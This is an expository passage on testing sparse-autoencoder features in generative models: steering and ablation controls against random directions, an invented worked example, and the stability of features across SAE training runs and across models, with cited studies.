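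### What an intervention has to show

Only an intervention can show that a generator uses a feature, and scores don't reliably predict the result. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), one score for selecting features was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of steering. Across four models, it had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases.

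Almost any large push will change a picture somehow, so a change by itself proves little. A convincing intervention should meet four conditions:

1. The effect grows as the push gets stronger.
2. The rest of the picture changes little.
3. The effect appears at strengths the model reaches on its own.
4. The effect is larger than that of random directions of equal size.

Testing a feature at only one steering strength can be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small language model that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the answers shifted from disclaimers towards the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength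 the disclaimers disappeared. The label was accurate near the feature's usual level but not at these higher strengths. Standard checks for repetitive or overlong text also missed some of the damage from steering, so a generator's pictures need more than one quality check.

A researcher can test whether an effect is specific by comparing the harm to the target with the harm to everything else. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this for artificial models by removing an SAE feature and taking the ratio of the two. A ratio near 1 means that removing the feature does general damage, even if its direction closely matches a true feature. An SAE direction can also point the opposite way from the feature it matches, and in one case in the paper, pushing it the wrong way produced a measured effect of exactly zero. Researchers should therefore try both directions before calling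 a feature inert.

*D-Scope* measures the change in a chosen area of a picture separately from the change outside it. In one example, the researchers steered a dress towards red. Doubling the steering strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the dress no closer to the target but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

Those strengths are fractions of the typical length of an activation at each denoising step. This makes strengths comparable between steps but doesn't guarantee that a push is within the feature's normal range. If activations typically have a length of 200, a strength of 0.15 adds a push of 30. A feature that never exceeds 10 in ordinary use would then be at three times its normal maximum. It is safer to measure each feature's own range and stay inside it.

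Pushing a model in random directions shows how much any push of the same size would change its output, but random pushes can also do damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched random pushes to the distortion caused by suppressing three features together. Suppressing the features filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random pushes. However, the random pushes also reduced the variety of the model's words by about a third. In an image generator, too, pushing along either a feature or a random direction may spoil the picture, so the test is whether the feature produces its particular change more than random directions do.

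### Testing an invented feature

Suppose feature 412 of an SAE trained on a diffusion model activates most strongly on images of curtains, crumpled paper and cabbage leaves. Viewers see a similarity in how the folds crowd together, but each describes it differently. When the feature is active, its activation is usually between 2 and 6.

The researchers generate pictures of cloth and leaves in which the feature is inactive. They mark an area in each and generate the picture again from the same noise and prompt, adding the feature's direction inside that area. Viewers see the feature's gallery and both versions of the area, in random order, and choose the version that looks more like the gallery. They don't have to name the feature, and if they guessed, they would choose the version with the added direction half the time.

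The researchers repeat all this with 20 random directions of the same length. They collect 400 choices for each direction at each strength and measure the change outside the area with LPIPS. The results, all invented, are:

| Strength | Feature 412 chosen | Random directions chosen, average | Best random direction | Change outside, feature 412 | Change outside, random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
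| 1.5 | 57% | 50% | 54% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 68% | 51% | 56% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 81% | 51% | 59% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 70% | 49% | 61% | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Up to a strength of 6, the effect grows steadily while the rest of the picture hardly changes. At 12, twice the normal maximum, the likeness weakens and the rest of the picture changes six times as much. Someone who had tried only 3 and 12 would have seen almost the same effect at both and might have concluded that it wasn't graded.

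The comparison with random directions matters for the second condition as well as the fourth. The researchers pushed only inside the marked area, so even a meaningless direction would mostly change that area. Feature 412 counts as precise only because, at a strength of 6, it changes the surroundings less than the random directions do.

If feature 412 were no better than a random direction, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first among the 21. Coming first is therefore reasonable evidence that a feature chosen in advance is real. But if the researchers had screened 5,000 features and none was real, about 238 would still have come first by chance. They would need to compare each feature with many more random directions, then use new pictures to retest the features that still came first.

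To test whether the generator normally relies on feature 412, the researchers remove it from pictures in which it is active. Suppose viewers now judge the original closer to the gallery than the edited picture 72 per cent of the time, compared with at most 57 per cent when the researchers remove an equal amount of a random direction. This would mean the generator was using the feature to draw those folds.

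A result near 50 per cent would be harder to interpret, because other features might compensate for the loss of feature 412. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of their three features left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three removed the content. The researchers would have to remove feature 412 together with similar features before concluding that the generator doesn't depend on it.

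Even if feature 412 passes every test, its direction may be only roughly right. A neighbouring direction with a cosine of 0.9 would move activations 90 per cent as far along feature 412's direction, and would probably pass too. The researchers could make a stricter comparison than one with random directions by using the average difference between activations for pictures with and without the crowded folds, calculated from examples that viewers had sorted. *D-Scope* makes a similar comparison with the difference between the original picture's activations and those of a picture made with the target prompt. The best single SAE features achieved up to 86 per cent of that direction's gain. However, *D-Scope* chose the best strength for each picture afterwards, which can make any direction look more effective than it is, so the strengths for random directions would need to be chosen in the same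 way.

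## Do the same features return in other training runs and other models?

Besides steering and ablating feature 412, a researcher could train a second SAE with a different random seed on the same activations and look for the feature there. The feature has a good chance of reappearing if it reflects something in the generator, but probably won't if it came only from the first SAE's initial weights. The researcher compares numbers rather than descriptions, so the test works the same way for a nameless feature as for one that represents snouts or wheels.

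### Matching two dictionaries

The features in an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 412 in one run might correspond to feature 3,071 in another. Researchers therefore compare the dictionary directions themselves, using the cosine. Suppose run A found the directions a1 = (1, 0, 0), a2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a3 = (0, 0, 1), and run B found b1 = (0, 0.6, 0.8), b2 = (0.96, 0.28, 0) and b3 = (0, 1, 0). Their cosines are:

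| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| a3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Matching each direction in A to its nearest neighbour in B gives all three a cosine above 0.7, a common threshold, but it matches a1 and a2 to the same direction. One-to-one assignment matches each direction to a different one and chooses the complete pairing with the highest average cosine. Here it pairs a1 with b2, a2 with b3 and a3 with b1, with an average of 0.79. The match for a2 is now only 0.60, below the threshold, so the two runs share two features out of three. With 20 directions in each run there are more than 10^18 possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

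Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost never that close. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, and afterwards no feature had a match above 0.7.

### Thirty per cent in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, first by dictionary directions and then by encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. Two SAEs trained on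 Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active, but the feature matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

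The overlap fell when the researchers made the SAE's dictionary larger or let more features be active at once, and rose when they trained it for longer. An older type of SAE, which penalises the total size of its activations, gave more consistent features than TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

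### Different axes for the same space

When a feature fails to return, the second SAE may have missed the structure behind it, or it may have divided the same structure differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated this by training 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated:

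reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs containing a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

A feature counted as stable if its rate was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable.

The unstable features contributed less to the model's output. They were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, yet this damaged GPT-2's predictions much less. Many responded to fragments of words. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. An image generator may not follow this pattern, because it has to draw small local details correctly.

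Individual unstable features rarely returned in other runs, although the space they covered together did. For example, one run might find the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might find (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so the runs share no features by the usual standard, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that in GPT-2, the main directions covered by one run's unstable features approximated the unstable features in other runs well.

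That space is large, however. It covers about 60 per cent of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features. Two random spaces of that size would also overlap a good deal, so a shared space is weaker evidence than a match between single features.

The researchers also reproduced the effect with artificial data, using 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The 80 features with unrelated directions returned in nearly every run, while the other 20, which all lay in one plane, returned only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small space can therefore make them unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

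Stability again depended on the type of SAE. With about 60 features active at a time, 81 per cent of the older type's features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it recovered less of the variance (83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for TopK). Training the TopK SAE on far more text reduced its share of unstable features only to about 8 per cent.

Comparing training runs revealed a failure that description scores did not. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for their feature descriptions, but few of their features returned from one run to the next.

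### Signs of stability in a single run

Training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for a way to predict which features would return using less. They trained three SAEs on another small Pythia model and calculated six statistics for each feature. The most informative was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82 per cent of the time. All six statistics together did so 87 per cent of the time.

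The stable features in crowded regions seem to be the same features in each run, not just different directions in a shared space. To check whether they had only been matched to a nearby direction, the researchers compared activations on the same text. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest candidates had a median of no more than 0.03. The researchers had expected crowded features to be less stable than isolated ones, but found the opposite. They thought an SAE could choose different directions in a crowded region each time, whereas every run would have to find an isolated one.

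Stability also depended heavily on how many features were active at a time. With 64 active, 64 per cent of features were stable, but with 256 only 3 per cent were. Many features in the second case had almost stopped activating, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. If an unnamed feature didn't return, a researcher would need to try other settings before dismissing it.

### An SAE built for stability

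These experiments all used language models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied vision models, measuring stability as the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across runs. Over four runs on DINOv2, a TopK SAE scored 0.54. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that about half the features return and the rest are new, but an average of 0.54 could also come from many partial matches.

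They suspected that standard SAEs were unstable because a dictionary direction can point anywhere, including where the model has no activations. Their archetypal SAE instead builds each direction as a weighted average of points taken from the data, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Given the points (4, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is (3, 0.5). No choice of weights can give (−1, 0). To keep the computation manageable, the researchers summarised all the activations with 32,000 points. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average:

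D = WC + Λ

C holds the points, W holds the weights, and Λ holds the departures, which are limited in size. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability and recovered 89.3 per cent of the variance, compared with 89.5 per cent for TopK.

Some of this agreement may come from the training setup. The points in C stay fixed during training, and the published pseudocode starts each direction at one of them. If two runs use the same points, they begin with the same dictionary, and its directions can move only a limited distance outside the region those points enclose.

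Two other tests suggest that the features themselves also improved. In one, the researchers made collages of four objects and tested whether the SAE had a separate feature for each kind of object. On DINOv2, the relaxed version was right 94 per cent of the time and TopK 81 per cent. Always answering "absent" would have been right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, assuming all objects were equally common, so TopK's score overstates how much it had learned. In the other test, the relaxed version's features came closer to the directions that image classifiers use for their classes. Both tests rely on known objects or classes, so neither shows whether unnamed features improved.

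The archetypal SAE found features in DINOv2 that probably wouldn't appear in a list of objects. One was active on the shadows of dogs, another on the edges of petals, and a third on barbers but not on their customers.

### Units shared by GANs and other vision models

Two SAEs trained on the same layer describe the same space, so researchers can compare their directions. A GAN and a classifier have different units, so a direction in one has no meaningful cosine with a direction in the other. Researchers can still compare how the units respond to the same pictures. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a way to do this without labels:

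1. The researchers generate 1,600 pictures with a GAN and record the grid of activations for each of its units.
2. They give the same pictures to another vision model, record its activations and resize the grids so that the positions line up.
3. They calculate the correlation between every unit in one model and every unit in the other, across all positions and pictures.
4. They keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
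5. They find GAN units that have matches in several models and group those that duplicate one another.

Correlation ignores differences of scale. If one unit's activations at four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 10, 10, 30 and 50, their correlation is exactly 1.

The researchers used three GANs and five other models: a classifier, two versions of DINO, CLIP and a masked autoencoder. In a typical comparison they found about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the shared concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. Others were contours, shading and skin tone, which the researchers called "non-semantic".

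Even the non-semantic examples have ordinary names, although a list of objects and parts would leave them out. The researchers numbered the concepts and showed each one on several pictures, but they didn't count how many concepts lacked a name. Their method could find a nameless feature, but these results don't show that it did.

Comparing models can also help correct a name. For one shared concept, the researchers generated new pictures that reproduced the matching activations, which showed that the units responded to the colour red and not to hats. They also removed things from pictures, such as the beer in a glass, by searching for a GAN input that lowered one shared unit's activation. This is weaker evidence than ablation that the model uses the unit, because changing the input can change many other units.

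Units in two models can match even when their label is wrong. In a picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO were both active where the tongue would normally be. The researchers saw this as a possible spurious correlation. The units might instead represent the area under a dog's nose, in which case the match would be real but the label "tongue" would be wrong.

The method failed on diffusion models. The researchers suspected that the noisy picture entering each step influences the result more than any single unit does, so units refine the picture rather than generate particular parts of it.

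### What happens in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided that difficulty by using diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. They generated 50,000 pictures with each and looked for matching units in DINOv2, in OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), and in Pixio, a masked autoencoder. The largest vision models had about 5 billion weights. They kept a pair only if each unit was the other's single closest match, a stricter rule than before.

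The number of shared units grew with the number of units in the models, N, according to a power law:

shared units = c × N^α

For the vision models, α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units, so the proportion that are shared is about 60 per cent lower. Two training runs of the same language model showed the same pattern. At the smallest size, 517 of 3,072 units had a match (17 per cent), compared with 5,178 of 98,304 (5 per cent) at the largest size tested this way.

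Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily. The same was true when the researchers shuffled the positions in one trained model so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's. The pattern therefore depends on what the models have learned, not just on having more units to compare.

To explain it, Dravid and colleagues propose that features compete for units. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The network has a budget proportional to N for giving features clean units of their own. If s_r measures how cleanly a unit represents feature r, the network maximises:

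sum over all features of r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r)

Because of the logarithm, making a clean feature cleaner brings little benefit. The best solution is s_r = (r0/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cut-off r0, and 0 for the rest. The cut-off grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to recognise in another model. An α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. Since any α between 0 and 1 can be fitted by choosing a suitable β, the growth curve alone is weak support for this account.

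But the account also predicts that shared units become cleaner as models grow and that the others do not. The researchers tested this by asking GPT-5.4 whether each unit's top 20 images had a single feature in common. As the models grew, the share of yes answers rose for shared units and fell for the others. The prompt noted that a common feature "may not be easily nameable but is still a single unifying pattern", which makes this test fairer to unnamed features than most. Still, GPT-5.4 had to describe any feature it found in words, and Shahgir and colleagues showed that some vision-language models overlook details that have no names.

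DINOv3 was an exception, because its number of shared units didn't rise steadily with size. Its training constrains the activations in intermediate layers, and the researchers suspect that this changes how individual units represent features.

If features compete in this way, matching units across models will mostly find the common and important features. A rare visual detail may be present in every model but spread over different units in each. Researchers could look for such details by comparing SAE features instead of units, but the choice of SAE would then affect the result.

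### Directions or landmarks?

All these comparisons assume that a feature is a direction or a unit. Researchers led by Fel and Wang question that assumption in a Kempner Institute study of DINOv2 (ICLR 2026). They trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features, which recovered more than 88 per cent of the variance with an average of 8 features active at a time.

Many of the features have no standard name. An "Elsewhere" concept is active everywhere in a picture except on a particular object, and it stops being active if someone removes the object. Its top-activating images would all show the object, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a detector of that object or of its background. The 50 features that mattered most for dividing pictures into regions all followed the borders of objects. Features for judging depth responded to converging lines, shadows, or changes between fine and smooth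 texture. Those that responded to texture changes resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

Some directions in the dictionary were much closer together than random directions would be, and others formed opposite pairs at the two ends of one scale. In a longer version of the paper, the Kempner Institute researchers warn that comparing features by cosine can make such pairs look unrelated. For example, two directions with a cosine of −0.95 lie on almost the same line but would fail a threshold of 0.7.

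The researchers propose what they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. In their view, the activation at one position in a picture is a sum of several parts, and each part is a weighted average of a few landmarks, or archetypes. For a patch of a rabbit, one part might lie near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours, and a third near "fluffy" among textures. If P1 to Pm are the regions that the weighted averages can reach, the set X of all possible activations is:

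X = P1 ⊕ P2 ⊕ … ⊕ Pm

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by taking one point from each region and adding them.

For example, suppose the animal landmarks are (4, 0) for "rabbit" and (0, 4) for "dog", and the texture landmarks are (1, 2) for "fluffy" and (1, 0) for "smooth". A patch that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter dog contributes (3, 1), and one halfway between fluffy and smooth contributes (1, 1). The activation is their sum, (4, 2). The patch can't be more rabbit-like than the rabbit landmark, whereas a feature represented as a direction can increase without limit. If the hypothesis is right, steering should work until the activation reaches the landmark, and then push it out of the range the model normally uses.

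Attention in transformers fits this description. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weighted average of vectors from across the picture, and the layer adds up the results. The researchers prove that the output therefore has the proposed form. But those vectors change from picture to picture, so the proof doesn't show that a model has fixed landmarks for things like "rabbit" and "fluffy".

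The researchers call their evidence from real activations preliminary. A straight line between two activations often passes through regions where DINOv2 has no activations, while a path that goes from neighbour to neighbour stays close to real ones. This is a problem for the simplest view, in which directions vary freely, but many curved shapes would give the same result, and a path through real activations is bound to stay near them. In another test, about ten archetypes per picture reconstructed the activations at least as well as an SAE. That comparison may favour the archetypes, because an SAE has to use the same dictionary for every picture. The researchers also found groups of archetypes that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. All of this evidence comes from one model.

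Even if the hypothesis is correct, we usually can't tell from the final activations which regions produced them. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one pointing up and the other down, but it is also the sum of three line segments. Someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether the model had two groups of three landmarks or three groups of two. The researchers suggest looking for the missing information in the attention weights and in each head's separate output.

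### Several features on one curve

A related problem is that an SAE can represent a continuously varying property in different ways. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on artificial data containing curved shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips. Depending on how many directions the SAE used at once, it gave each small part of a shape its own feature, covered the whole shape with a few shared features, or did something in between, with features covering overlapping regions of different sizes.

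In SAEs trained on real language models, several features each covered part of a single shape. In one example, activations for temperature lay along a curve, with a feature for cold weather active at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Each label was accurate for its part of the curve, but neither described temperature as a whole. Goodfire now groups features that tend to be active on the same inputs, then examines the shape each group covers. Its researchers used this method, which doesn't require naming the features, to find several such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B.

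The same thing could happen with visual properties that form a circle, such as hue or the orientation of a curve. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest features from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match. Comparing whole groups of features would show that both SAEs found the same circle.

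### Agreement with a common cause

Features can also match because the runs had something else in common. In an earlier project, researchers matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of a language model. Paulo and Belrose later learned that all the SAEs had started from the same seed, and they think the good results probably depended on that. Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. used different seeds but gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim et al. acknowledge that this probably makes the runs easier to match, and they haven't tested whether their features would return if the order changed.

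Models can also share features because they were trained on similar pictures. Most of the models in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet, so several of them might develop high-low frequency detectors because blurred backgrounds are common in photographs. The match would be real, but it wouldn't show that a generator uses the contrast to generate images. Lim and colleagues similarly point out that SAE features that respond to the same inputs don't necessarily have the same effect on the model. Researchers could check this by removing the matching feature from each run and comparing what changes.

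A feature that doesn't return in another model may still be real. Suppose someone trains the same generator twice and only the first version learns a feature for the way folds crowd together. SAEs trained on the second version wouldn't find it, even though every SAE trained on the first might. Someone trying to fix a flaw in the first generator would only need the feature to return in new SAEs trained on that generator.
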